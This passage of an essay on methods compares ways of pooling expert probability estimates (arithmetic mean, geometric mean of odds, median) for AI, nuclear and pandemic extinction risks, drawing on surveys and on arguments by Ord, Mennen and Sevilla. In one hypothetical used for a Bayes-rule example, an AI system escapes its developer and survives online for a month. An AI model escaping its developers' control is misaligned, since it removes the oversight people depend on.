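The first and fifth rows deserve more attention than they have had. Bates takes the closeness of 23.2% and 18.7% as a sign that people's answers were consistent. But when the geometric mean of odds pools people's own products, it gives 2.3%, a tenth of what the same rule gives for their direct answers. Many respondents must have given an overall probability far above the one that their own six answers imply. The pooling rule can't explain this, and it affects how much weight either the 1.6% or the 9.7% deserves. (Which rule is right for this survey is part of the argument for averaging probabilities.)

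The geometric mean also depends on how Bates handled answers of 0% and 100%. Bates changed them to 1% and 99%, so a zero could cut a product by a factor of 100 at most. Replacing zeros with a smaller number would have lowered the 1.6% but barely changed the 9.7%.

### Four estimates of nuclear war

Estimates for nuclear war often have a much smaller spread, and the choice of pooling rule has a much smaller effect. Luisa Rodriguez collected four estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war in *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

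| Source | What it measures | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Historical record | One wartime use of nuclear weapons in 74 years | 1.40% |
| Lugar survey of experts, 2005 | Median of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years | 2.21% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Median of 30% for nuclear wars killing at least a million people by 2100 | 0.39% |
| Superforecasters, 2018 | Average of 1% for a fatal nuclear attack by a state before 2021 | 0.40% |

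The arithmetic mean of the four estimates is 1.10%, which is the figure Rodriguez uses. She says formal Bayesian updating would have been better, but she took the simple average for lack of time. The geometric mean of odds is about 0.84% and the median is 0.90%. The highest estimate is less than six times the lowest, and the arithmetic mean is only 1.3 times the geometric mean of odds.

Rodriguez's article first gave the superforecasters' average as 2%, then corrected it to 1%. The correction lowered her pooled figure from 1.17% to 1.10%, or by 6%. It would have lowered the geometric mean of odds by about 12%, because the corrected estimate was one of the low ones.

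The same article's estimates for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia are more widely spread, at 0.9%, 0.24% and 0.01% a year. Rodriguez reports their arithmetic mean, 0.38%, but their geometric mean of odds is 0.13%. Switching from the first rule to the second lowers a US–Russian war's share of all nuclear-war risk from about 35% to about 16%. The highest estimate covers only accidental war and is itself the median of a range from 0.02% to 7%, so taking the mean of that range would have given a different input.

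None of these figures can go straight into a ranking of extinction risks. Compounded over a hundred years, 1.10% a year comes to 67% and 0.84% to 57%. Both would put nuclear war far ahead of nearly every estimate of AI risk, but the comparison would be meaningless because the nuclear figures are for war and the AI estimates are for human extinction. The conference participants put nuclear extinction by 2100 at 1%, a thirtieth of their figure for a nuclear war with a million deaths, so the step from war to extinction matters far more here than the choice between the two averages.

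### Setting a pooled figure beside somebody else's

Many readers of such work make a *mixed comparison*, setting an AI figure pooled by one rule beside a nuclear or biological figure that was pooled by another rule or comes from a single author. For example, readers may be tempted to compare Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30, with Bates's figures because it is so well known.

| Figure set beside AI | AI at 1.6% | AI at 9.7% |
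|---|---|---|
| Ord, engineered pandemics, 3.3% | Half as likely | 3 times as likely |
| Oxford conference, engineered pandemic, 2% | Slightly less likely | 5 times as likely |
| Oxford conference, nuclear wars, 1% | 1.6 times as likely | 10 times as likely |
| Ord, nuclear war, 0.1% | 16 times as likely | 97 times as likely |

AI ranks below engineered pandemics when the AI estimates are pooled by the geometric mean of odds, but above them with the arithmetic mean. Nuclear war ranks below AI under both rules. The choice of rule changes the order whenever the other hazard's fixed estimate lies between AI's two pooled estimates, here 1.6% and 9.7%. That range is wide because the experts' AI estimates vary widely.

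This shows how sensitive the comparison is, but it isn't evidence that either hazard is greater. Bates's figures are conditional on somebody building AGI, have no end year and cover only AI that escapes human control. Ord's estimate covers the period to 2120 and isn't conditional on any technology being developed. Allowing for the chance that nobody builds AGI by 2120 would lower Bates's figures, and including deliberate misuse of AI would raise them. Either adjustment might be as large as the twofold gap between 1.6% and 3.3%.

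A mixed comparison also isn't strictly a rank reversal, because the pandemic figure can't change with the pooling rule. If the same 42 people had answered a similar chain of questions about pandemics, both hazards would have had a pooled figure under each rule. If the pandemic answers had also shown a sixfold gap between the rules, with an arithmetic mean of 3.3% and a geometric mean of odds of about 0.6%, AI would have ranked first under both.

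Comparing a geometric mean with one person's estimate creates another mismatch. Somebody who sees a 10% chance that the pandemic risk is 30%, and a 90% chance that it is 0.3%, should report about 3.3%, the probability-weighted arithmetic mean. If Ord reasoned in roughly this way, his figure is an arithmetic mean over his own uncertainty, while the 1.6% is a geometric mean of the differing estimates from Bates's respondents.

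The same problem arises outside surveys. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, looked for historical parallels to the arrival of a more capable species, such as the large animals that died out soon after humans reached their territory. The share of species that went extinct ranged from 0 to 67% across these parallels, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524%. The arithmetic mean is above Ord's estimate for pandemics and the conference medians for pandemics and nuclear war, while the geometric mean is below all three. The geometric mean also depends heavily on how Freitas Groff handled the zero.

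Some mixed comparisons give the same ranking under a different rule. The AI researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2% are both above all four figures in the table, so AI ranks the same with either. Their geometric mean of odds could still change AI's place. It can't be calculated from the published median and mean, and a moderate number of very low answers would be enough to bring it under 3.3%.

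## The argument for averaging probabilities

Bates's simulated answers gave 1.6% when pooled by the geometric mean of odds and 9.7% when pooled by the arithmetic mean. Several critics replied that only the 9.7% figure could serve as a probability. Their reasoning uses only elementary probability theory and applies equally to nuclear war and pandemics.

### One right estimate among several

Take the five invented AI answers again (20%, 5%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%). Suppose that exactly one of the five people is right and that an analyst has no idea which. Each person then has a one in five chance of being right. By the *law of total probability*, the analyst multiplies each person's estimate by the chance that this person is right and adds up the results:

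P(extinction) = P(person 1 is right) × p₁ + … + P(person 5 is right) × p₅

Every weight is 1/5, so the answer is the arithmetic mean, 5.0%. Suppose a million planets like ours are split into five groups of 200,000, and each person's estimate is correct for a different group. Extinction happens on 40,000 planets in the first group, 10,000 in the second, and about 220 in the other three together, which is 5.0% of the million. The geometric mean of odds would predict only about 1,060 extinctions.

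Statisticians call this a *mixture model*. According to Alex Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds*, it holds when one expert gives well-calibrated probabilities that take all the available information into account, the other experts add nothing useful, and the analyst can't tell who the good expert is even after seeing the answers. If the analyst trusts some experts more than others, the same formula gives a weighted arithmetic mean.

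### Expected loss and Ord's examples

The expected number of deaths from a hazard is its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill, so it is proportional to the probability. Suppose two programmes cost the same, and each would cut the probability of extinction from its hazard by 1% of its current value. With eight billion people alive, the AI programme would save an expected 16 million lives by person 1's estimate and 80 by person 5's. Averaged over all five people, the expected number of lives saved is about 4.0 million for the AI programme and 340,000 for the nuclear programme, the same as if calculated from the arithmetic mean probabilities of 5.0% and 0.42%. Using the geometric mean of odds instead gives about 84,000 for the AI programme and 250,000 for the nuclear one, so the nuclear programme would be funded.

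Toby Ord defends the arithmetic mean with the example of a choice between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with an unknown probability. One expert puts that probability at 10%, and another at 0.1% or lower.

| Second expert's estimate | Gamble's value under the mean | Gamble's value under the geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.25 | 5.2 |
| 0.0000001% | 25 | 0.005 |
| 0% | 25 | 0 |

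The gamble is worth taking in every row if we use the mean, and in none if we use the geometric mean of odds. In the second row, the geometric mean of odds would still imply turning down the gamble if the prize were 500,000, although one of the two experts thinks that gamble is worth 50,000. Ord finds this crazy. He thinks that with such a prize, if one expert puts the chance of winning at 10%, one should take the gamble however low the other expert's estimate is.

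A weighted average of the two experts' probabilities matches the geometric mean of odds if the first expert's weight is about 9.5% in the first row and about one in 9,500 in the second. The first expert is the same in both rows, so using the geometric mean in effect treats the second expert's confidence as evidence that the first is wrong. That could be reasonable if the second expert is well calibrated, but good calibration is a strong assumption to make about a survey respondent who gives a very small number.

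Ord's other example is a rented house. One surveyor puts the chance that it collapses on any given night at 50%, and another puts it at 0.00000000001%. The geometric mean of odds is about one in three million, which suggests that the house is safe to sleep in, but Ord thinks the guest should stay elsewhere.

Critics found both surveyors unbelievable and the mean of 25% absurd, since rented houses hardly ever collapse. One would have ignored both figures and used the usual rate of collapse. Another argued that competent forecasters would almost never disagree by this much, and that if the second surveyor would bet heavily at such odds, her figure should count for a great deal. Ord answered that scientists often give such numbers because they build a model, calculate 10⁻¹², and report that as the probability without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. The one-in-a-trillion answers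 about AI may well have arisen in a similar way.

The usual rate of collapse is a good reason to trust one surveyor more than the other, but not to use a different average. If the guest gives the alarmed surveyor only a one in a thousand chance of being right, the mixture gives a risk of 0.05% a night. That is still about 1,600 times the geometric mean of odds, and probably enough to make most people book another room.

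### When the outcome isn't proportional to the probability

Ord also gives a case that seems to count against averaging probabilities. Two experts put the annual chance that an institution fails at 10% and 0.1%, and someone wants to know how long the institution will last. At a constant annual risk p, the expected lifespan is 1/p years.

| Method | Annual risk | Expected lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the risks | 5.05% | 19.8 years |
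| Geometric mean of odds | about 1% | about 100 years |
| Average of the two lifespans, 10 and 1,000 years | 0.198% | 505 years |

Ord prefers the last method. The annual risk that corresponds to 505 years is the *harmonic mean* of the two estimates, which is one divided by the average of 1/p₁ and 1/p₂.

The general principle is that the right average depends on how the outcome varies with p. If the value at stake is proportional to some function f(p), a mixture of n experts gives the same expected value as a single probability of

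pooled p = f⁻¹( [f(p₁) + … + f(pₙ)] / n )

where f⁻¹ undoes f. When f(p) is p itself, as with expected deaths, this is the arithmetic mean. When f(p) is 1/p, it is the harmonic mean. The geometric mean of odds results only if the value at stake is proportional to the log-odds, so that going from one in a billion to one in a million matters as much as going from 0.1% to 50%. It is hard to think of a loss of life that works this way.

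Jaime Sevilla, who recommends the geometric mean of odds as a default, objected that a best estimate of a probability shouldn't depend on its later use. Ord replied that any single number loses information about the spread that some decisions need. Both seem to be right, because the institution question concerns many events, one for each year. The chance that the institution fails in its first year is 5.05%, the arithmetic mean. The risk falls in later years, because each year of survival is evidence against the 10% estimate, as in the earlier example of annual risks. The experts' chances that it lasts fifty years are 0.5% and 95%, which average to 48%. A constant annual risk of 5.05% would give 7.5%, and a constant 0.198% would give 91%. Averaging probabilities therefore works here too, as long as the analyst averages the probability of each event she cares about instead of using one annual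 rate.

The choice of outcome can reverse a ranking of hazards. If the five people's answers were risks per century that stayed constant forever, their average expected time to extinction would be about 20 million years if AI were the only hazard and about 43,000 years if nuclear war were. Nuclear war would look much worse because person 5's answer would imply that AI takes a hundred million years to kill everyone. Few people think that AI risk will stay constant for even one century, so this comparison matters little in practice. For deaths before 2100, which the surveys ask about, the loss is proportional to p.

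### Risks that have to add up

Mennen's other main argument is about coherence. Three experts consider three events, A, B and C, exactly one of which will happen.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Arithmetic mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

The odds on A are 1:1, 1:3 and 1:3, and their geometric mean is about 1:2.1, or 32.5%. The three pooled figures add up to 97.4%, even though one of the events is certain to happen. The rule also gives "A or B" 67.5%, but the separate figures for A and B add up to 65%. Mennen points out that any rule that treats the experts alike and the events alike must give each event here a probability of one third.

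The arithmetic mean always passes this test because it has a property called *marginalization*. Pooling the experts' whole distributions and then reading off the probability of one event gives the same answer as pooling their probabilities for that event alone.

The failure looks much worse when events are rare and people worry about different hazards. Suppose three people all put total extinction risk at 30%. One attributes 28 percentage points to AI and one point each to nuclear war and pandemics, another attributes the 28 points to nuclear war, and the third to pandemics. The arithmetic mean gives each hazard 10%, for a total of 30%. The geometric mean of odds gives each hazard 3.3%, for a total of 9.9%, even though all three people agree on the total. In the XPT, the geometric means for three hazards added up to a little under half of the pooled total, and some of that gap probably arose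 in this way.

Even the ranking of the hazards can depend on how an analyst divides them. Suppose one person puts engineered pandemics at 9% and natural ones at 1%, another reverses those figures, and both put nuclear war at 8%. If the analyst pools their totals for pandemics, she gets 10% and ranks pandemics first. If she pools each kind separately by the geometric mean of odds and adds the results, she gets 6.1% and ranks nuclear war first. The arithmetic mean gives 10% for pandemics either way.

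A reader proposed rescaling the pooled figures so that they add up to 100%, but a rescaled figure depends on which other outcomes the analyst asks about. Here A gets 32.5% if the experts answer only about A, and one third if they also answer about B and C. Mennen replied that the extra questions can raise A's probability but never lower it. An analyst would therefore know before asking that the figure was likely to go up, and a sensible estimate shouldn't move in a predictable direction.

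*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* sets out both calculations for the same three experts and argues that the difference doesn't count against averaging log-odds, because merging outcomes affects Bayesian updating too. Suppose some evidence is certain to appear if B is true and can't appear if C is true. The probability that it appears if A is false then depends on how likely a person thinks B is relative to C. Someone who thinks B three times as likely as C would say 75%, and someone who thinks the reverse would say 25%. They disagree about what the evidence implies for "not A" even though they agree about what it implies for B and for C.

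This is true, and it shows that grouping outcomes matters more than it seems to. But a person who does the calculation properly gets the same probability for A whether she groups B and C before or after updating. The geometric mean of odds lacks that consistency, so the objection still seems to hold. The inconsistency may not matter much when ranking hazards, but it is a serious defect when dividing a budget among them in proportion to their risk.

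### The dispute over Bates's 1.6%

The critics of the 1.6% figure used the mixture argument. One described flipping a fair coin to choose between two other coins, which land heads 99% and 1% of the time. The overall chance of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9%, and so is the geometric mean for tails.

The example as first stated did not work against Bates, who had averaged odds. The geometric mean of 99:1 and 1:99 is 1:1, which is the right answer. The critic accepted this and offered an asymmetric version, in which the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, so it is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 20%. The true chance is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives a chance of about 9%, which would lead someone to turn the bet down.

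Another critic used Bates's own simulated results, which Bates had described as chances of living in different kinds of world, with a 7.6% chance of a world where the risk exceeds 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability, so if Bates's description is right, the overall figure can't be 1.6%.

In reply, Bates defended the geometric mean of odds only weakly and said that the shape of the distribution mattered more than any summary of it. He gave the example of a neighbourhood where the average annual risk of an electrical fire is 10%. If a bad electrician wired some of the houses, each house has a risk of either 50% or 1%, and an owner's best move is to find out who wired hers. The critic who had proposed the coins answered that splitting a probability in this way adds nothing by itself, because a 10% risk can be described as an even chance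 of 9.9% or 10.1%, or as an even chance of 1% or 19%, and both descriptions imply the same bets. In the critic's view, splitting helps in judging a policy only if the parts differ in things the policy can't change, so that one can work out the policy's effect in each part and then average the results.

For this survey the arithmetic mean seems the better choice. The 1.6% figure would be defensible if the 5,000 simulated results were the considered forecasts of 5,000 competent people, but the computer assembled each one from different people's answers. That mixing makes even the 9.7% doubtful, since keeping each person's answers together gave 17.3%. The dispute mattered for the contest because, by the coin critic's reckoning, the Future Fund's own assumptions implied about 3% by 2043 and 9% by 2100, so a result of 9.7% gave the fund little reason to change its mind.

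### One loud respondent, a lottery and an insider

If one person in a group of ten answers 50%, the mean can't be lower than 5%, even if the other nine have good reasons for a tiny figure. In general, the mean can't be lower than any one person's estimate divided by the size of the group. Sevilla used this to answer the complaint that a single zero drags the geometric mean of odds to zero, since one person can dominate either rule. But the zero is the more serious problem, because it has its full effect in a group of any size, while the minimum set by one high estimate shrinks as the group grows. Among 150 people, a lone 50% guarantees a mean of only 0.33%.

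The floor is most misleading in the earlier lottery example, where one person's estimate of one in ten makes a ticket look like a bargain. But the mixture argument justifies the mean here only if that person has a one in ten chance of being right, and anyone who knows how lotteries work would give him almost none. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI, so an analyst can't dismiss a high estimate on the same grounds. She can still give it less than equal weight, but she has to explain why.

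Sevilla argues against the mean with an example in which an outsider with little information says 10%, while an insider with privileged information says either 0.1% or 0.01%. The mean is about 5% in both cases, so it barely reflects a tenfold change in the insider's estimate. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

Mennen objected that this relies on an extra, unstated assumption. If the analyst knows who the insider is, she should give that person more weight under any pooling rule. If she doesn't, a very low number is no sign of inside knowledge. In Mennen's example, two experts predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert is claiming special knowledge, and gives that sequence the higher probability.

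It is unclear which of these pictures fits extinction risk. A forecaster who answers 0.001% because humanity has survived so far resembles the expert who gives every sequence the same chance, while a respondent who says 20% because of a specific argument about AI resembles the one who singles out a sequence. In the XPT, the specialists' median estimates of extinction risk were higher than the superforecasters' for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens. The specialists may be the insiders here, but many of them came from organisations that exist because of concern about these risks, so their higher figures may reflect selection as much as knowledge.

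### Rival models and considered judgements

Sevilla accepts that the arithmetic mean is exactly right for combining models when only one model's assumptions can be true. He doubts that people's considered judgements work this way, because a careful forecaster has already weighed several models, and the chance that other people are right, before giving a number. No single forecast is then "the right one", and his best guess is that the geometric mean of odds suits such forecasts better. He put this forward with low confidence and called it a poor argument, since it rests on intuition about what careful forecasts are like.

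It does identify the weakest point in the case for the mean. The mixture model assumes that exactly one respondent is right and the rest add nothing, which is never literally true of 88 superforecasters. The mean can still be a fair approximation if people's answers mostly reflect which of a few incompatible views of the world they hold. The case for the mean depends more on how well extinction forecasts fit that description than on any of the coin and lottery examples.

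Ord himself gave the clearest example of the mean failing. Someone shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one card each to A, B and C, and the highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each, without hearing the other, says that C has a 50% chance of winning. A player who held the king would have said 0%, so C must have it and is certain to win, but any average of the two forecasts is 50%. Sevilla regards this case as unusual because each forecast is much more informative when combined with the other, whereas in ordinary forecasting each extra opinion tends to add less than the one before. Still, the example shows that the numbers alone can't determine the right answer. The case for averaging probabilities also depends on a particular assumption about the respondents.

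### The effect on the ranking

If that assumption holds, the hazard with the highest upper estimates will usually rank first. If a tenth of the respondents put AI at 20%, they add two percentage points to its mean, so AI will rank above any hazard that everyone puts below 1%. A single high estimate has less effect in a large group, so the ranking depends on both how high the top estimates are and how many people give them.

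In the invented set, AI stays first even if the analyst gives much less weight to the two people who think it likelier than nuclear war. They have 40% of the total weight when everyone counts equally. Nuclear war would rank first only if the analyst cut their combined weight to about 1.4%, split equally between them.

The mean forecast for extinction by 2030 in the first stage of the XPT very probably ranked AI first because one superforecaster answered 21.9%. Equal weighting gives that person a one in 88 chance of being right. If the mean for nuclear war was 16 times its median, as it was for extinction by 2100, AI would stay first unless the analyst put that chance below about one in 1,400. Many people would put it lower for a forecast of extinction within eight years, and for them even a properly weighted mean would rank nuclear war first.

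## The arguments for averaging log-odds and for the median

The mixture argument is about a single moment, when an analyst has a set of answers and doesn't know whose is right. The main theoretical argument for averaging log-odds is about what happens when new evidence arrives later.

### Pooling before or after the news

Suppose Ann puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 10%, and Ben puts it at 0.1%. Then an AI system escapes from its developer and survives on the internet for a month. Ann and Ben agree that such an escape has an 80% chance of happening if AI will cause extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance if it won't. The escape is four times as likely in the first case, so by Bayes' rule each of them multiplies their odds by four.

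An analyst can pool Ann's and Ben's original estimates and then multiply the pooled odds by four, or let them update first and then pool their new estimates.

| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.05%, then 17.5% | 30.8% and 0.40%, then 15.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.04%, then 4.05% | 30.8% and 0.40%, then 4.05% |

The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether we update on new evidence before or after pooling, because multiplying everyone's odds by four multiplies their geometric mean by four. Madansky introduced this property in 1964 and called it *external Bayesianity*. To an outsider, the group looks like one person who updates correctly. This property would let someone update the XPT's pooled 2022 figures without going back to the participants.

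Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian formula for a group whose members share a common likelihood. Members share a common likelihood if they agree how probable the data are under each hypothesis. The pool's weights can't be negative and must add up to one, and equal weights give the ordinary geometric mean of odds. In *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (1986), Genest, McConway and Schervish described every externally Bayesian rule and worked out when such a rule reduces to a geometric average, so the uniqueness depends on the conditions.

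People who disagree about AI often disagree about what new evidence implies, so assuming a common likelihood is restrictive. The XPT follow-up survey gives a rough idea of how far the assumption holds. When respondents supposed that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, the odds implied by the superforecasters' median rose by a factor of about 4.5, and those implied by the AI experts' median by about 3.1. These factors are fairly close, but they compare extinction caused by AI with extinction from any cause.

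Genest's theorem is about whole probability distributions. On a single yes-or-no question, the median is also externally Bayesian. Multiplying everyone's odds by four leaves people in the same order, so with an odd number of answers the same person stays in the middle and the median odds also rise fourfold. External Bayesianity is therefore an argument against the arithmetic mean, but not a reason to choose between the median and the geometric mean of odds when pooling answers to "AI extinction, yes or no".

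External Bayesianity may not be much of an argument against the arithmetic mean either. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), report Madansky's finding that for two people the mean passes this test only if one person has all the weight, both thought the evidence equally likely, or both agree about the hazard once they have the evidence. They doubt that failing is a fault. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday, and the newspaper reports that it did. The one who expected this now has the better record, so he should get more weight from then on, but external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same.

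Ann gave the escape a 26% chance of happening, because she thought a dangerous world fairly likely, and Ben gave it 20.1%. If the analyst multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave the escape, the weights go from 50:50 to about 56:44. The weighted mean of 30.8% and 0.40% is then 17.5%, the same as in the other order. *Opinion Pooling* credits Raiffa with the general proof. The inconsistency in the table comes from keeping the weights equal after the evidence has favoured Ann, so an analyst who averages probabilities can avoid it by updating the weights.

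### How much of the evidence the average keeps

Averaging log-odds can also be read as averaging the evidence behind people's opinions. Pettigrew and Weisberg give the example of two people who start from the same prior and toss the same coin separately. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 in 100. Each reports a probability for every possible bias of the coin. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses. The geometric pool of their opinions matches what someone with the same prior would believe after 50 heads in 100 tosses, so it is centred on the right value but reflects only half the evidence. The arithmetic pool does worse, with one peak near 30% and another near 70%, although the combined data point clearly to 50%.

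The geometric pool loses more of a group's combined evidence as the group grows, and with 50 people it keeps only a fiftieth. Multiplying the probabilities without taking the root would keep all of it, but people who pool repeatedly would then count the same evidence again each time. XPT participants debated for months before giving their final answers, so each answer already reflected some of the others' arguments. Multiplying those answers would have counted the shared arguments more than once, which is a reason to prefer some kind of average.

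The coin result concerns opinions about the coin's bias. For predictions of the next toss, a result proved by Pettigrew and Weisberg favours the arithmetic mean. When the samples are the same size, pooling the opinions about the bias geometrically gives the same prediction as taking the arithmetic mean of the two predictions. This holds for a wide family of priors, including the uniform one.

Suppose two analysts study accidents in different sets of laboratories, both starting from a uniform prior. One finds 10 accidents in 1,000 laboratory-years and predicts a 1.10% chance of an accident in the next year. The other finds none in 1,000 and predicts 0.10%.

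| Method | Predicted chance |
|---|---|
| Combine the data, 10 accidents in 2,000 laboratory-years | 0.55% |
| Arithmetic mean of the two predictions | 0.60% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the two predictions | 0.33% |

A survey answer about extinction is a prediction of an event, like the analysts' figures, so the arithmetic mean would be the better choice if such answers came from counting accidents in separate samples. Hardly any do, but the example still shows that "averaging the evidence" doesn't necessarily mean averaging the log-odds of the survey answers. Pettigrew and Weisberg call their overall verdict on geometric pooling "a mixed bag". They add that when people can tell each other their evidence, doing so is often easier than reconstructing it from their probabilities.

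### Experts who hear the news at different times

A commenter under *Average probabilities, not log odds* built a simulation in which averaging log-odds performs best. An event's probability starts at 50% and changes as news comes in. Its expected future value always equals its present value (it is a *martingale*). At the end, the event happens with the final probability. Each expert sees the current probability at one random moment, but nobody knows whose moment came last.

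The best forecast would be that of the expert who looked last, because that expert knew everything the others knew. An analyst can't identify that expert, but forecasts far from 50% tend to come from later moments, so they deserve the extra weight that averaging log-odds gives them. In the simulation, averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and its advantage grew when the news was more dramatic. Extremizing, which pushes the pooled forecast further from 50%, would not have helped, because the other experts had no information that the last one lacked.

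The starting point of 50% matters a great deal, and few people would start there for human extinction. Suppose instead that 1,000 hazards each start at 1%. An early expert has heard no news and says 1% for all of them. A later expert has heard news that moves 100 of the hazards to 9.1% and the other 900 to 0.1%, so the average is still 1%. Her figures are correct, so about ten of the catastrophes will happen.

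| | 100 worse hazards | 900 milder hazards | Catastrophes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later expert | 9.1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.05% | 0.55% | 10 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.1% | 0.32% | 5.9 |

The geometric mean of odds is closer for the milder hazards but further off for the worse ones, and it predicts only about six of the ten catastrophes. Beyond this example, it underestimates rare events on average whenever every forecaster is *calibrated* (events to which they give 1% happen 1% of the time, and so on). The arithmetic mean of calibrated forecasts is right on average over many events, and for rare events the geometric mean of odds is usually lower, so it must be too low on average.

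By contrast, Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that averaging calibrated forecasts gives results that aren't extreme enough. The middle column shows this, with a mean of 0.55% for hazards whose true probability is 0.1%. So if the experts are calibrated, the mean isn't extreme enough for individual hazards but gives the right total, while the geometric mean of odds understates the total.

Neyman and Roughgarden also assume calibrated experts when they defend the logarithmic pool. A calibrated expert who says 0.1% must have strong evidence, while one who says 50% may have none, so the pool should follow the first expert more closely. This is sensible for forecasters who have shown good calibration at 0.1%, but nobody has shown it for extinction at any probability. The argument also depends on 50% being what people say when they know nothing. On extinction, people who know nothing might say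 a much lower number, so the person who says 20% might be the one claiming to have strong evidence.

The guarantee in Neyman and Roughgarden's 2021 paper, the source of the extremizing exponent described earlier, applies when experts' information has *diminishing returns*. Roughly, this means that the more people have already shared what they know, the less one more person can add. Averaging the estimates and then pushing the result away from the common starting point then has a better worst case than plain averaging, measured against the estimate of someone who knows everything the experts know.

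Diminishing returns seem plausible for people who have read the same arguments about AI, though not for Ord's card players, who learn much more together than separately. But the proof concerns estimates of ordinary quantities under squared error. Sevilla extended it to log-odds, and Neyman has cautioned that it isn't clear what the starting point would mean there and that the exponent should come from data. The theorem supports pushing an average away from the starting point, which could mean raising it for hazards that start at 1%. It doesn't show that the average should be one of log-odds.

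### What counts as accurate

The two averages also match two different ways of scoring forecasts. *Squared error*, also called the *Brier score*, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *Log loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. Neyman and Roughgarden's *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* shows that, for scores like these, the matching pool is the one with the largest guaranteed improvement over using the forecast of one person picked at random.

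The table shows the improvement over a random pick when two people say 10% and 50%. A negative number means the random pick does better.

| Pooled figure | Squared error, event happens | Squared error, it doesn't | Log loss, event happens | Log loss, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean of odds, 25% | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

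The arithmetic mean improves on the experts' average squared error by the same amount whatever happens, and the geometric mean of odds does the same for log loss. The analyst therefore has to decide which errors matter. Under squared error, forecasts of 0.1% and 0.0001% score practically the same whether or not the event happens. Under log loss, they score practically the same if the event doesn't happen, but if it does, the loss is 6.9 for the first and 13.8 for the second. Someone who cares about the difference between those forecasts has some reason to prefer log loss, but a decision based on expected deaths depends on the probability itself.

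Elkin and Pettigrew give two more arguments that depend on how one measures accuracy. If a group figure isn't a weighted arithmetic mean of the members' probabilities, there is another figure that every member expects to be more accurate. This rules out very little on a yes-or-no question, because any number between the lowest and highest answers is a weighted mean of them. It rules out more when there are three or more outcomes. In the earlier three-outcome example, two experts each nearly ruled out a different outcome and gave the third 49.98%, and the logarithmic pool gives the third 94.6%. Both experts would reject that figure in advance. But if each had good evidence for ruling out one outcome, they would both accept something like it after talking to each other, so their agreement beforehand isn't a very good guide to what the group figure should be.

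The other argument is that the group figure should have the smallest total distance from the members' opinions. If distance is measured by squared differences, the arithmetic mean is closest. If it is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is related to log loss, the geometric pool is closest. On a single question, the median has the smallest total of absolute differences. Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no pooling strategy works for every occasion, which seems right given that each average is best under its own measure.

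### The case for the median

The median doesn't require choosing a scale. In "1 in" form, the five invented AI answers are 1 in 5, 1 in 20, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Averaging the numbers after "1 in" gives 1 in 202,205, or 0.0005%, while averaging the probabilities gives 5.0%, about ten thousand times as much. The median is 1 in 1,000 either way. With an odd number of answers, any conversion that preserves or exactly reverses their order leaves the same answer in the middle. Zeros also need no special treatment unless about half the group answered zero.

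As long as fewer than half the answers are wild, the median also stays between the lowest and highest of the others. Among 88 superforecasters, 43 could mistype their answers or misread the question without pushing the median outside the range of the other 45. A single such answer can make the arithmetic mean many times too high, or bring the geometric mean of odds arbitrarily close to zero.

The median gives less protection against extreme answers when the sensible answers themselves cover many orders of magnitude. Suppose a tenth of a group gives absurdly high answers to every question and the other answers are lognormal, with about the spreads found in the XPT (1.7 powers of ten for AI and 1.1 for nuclear war). The absurd answers would raise the median by about 70% for AI and 40% for nuclear war. That could change the order of two hazards with similar medians, but the same answers would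 distort the mean much more.

The median also discourages exaggeration. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% and knows that most others say 0.1% can raise the mean further by answering 90%, but that answer has the same effect on the median as 5% would. This matters for hazards that have committed advocates, though the XPT's prizes for predicting other people's forecasts gave participants little reason to exaggerate.

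### What the median leaves out

The median resists extreme answers because it ignores how far apart the estimates are, and sometimes that distance is what matters most. If 50 out of 101 people put AI extinction at 50%, the other 51 put it at 0.1%, and all 101 put nuclear extinction at 0.2%, the median ranks nuclear extinction as likelier.

| Rule | AI | Nuclear war | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
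| Arithmetic mean | 24.8% | 0.2% | AI |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.0% | 0.2% | AI |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.2% | Nuclear war |

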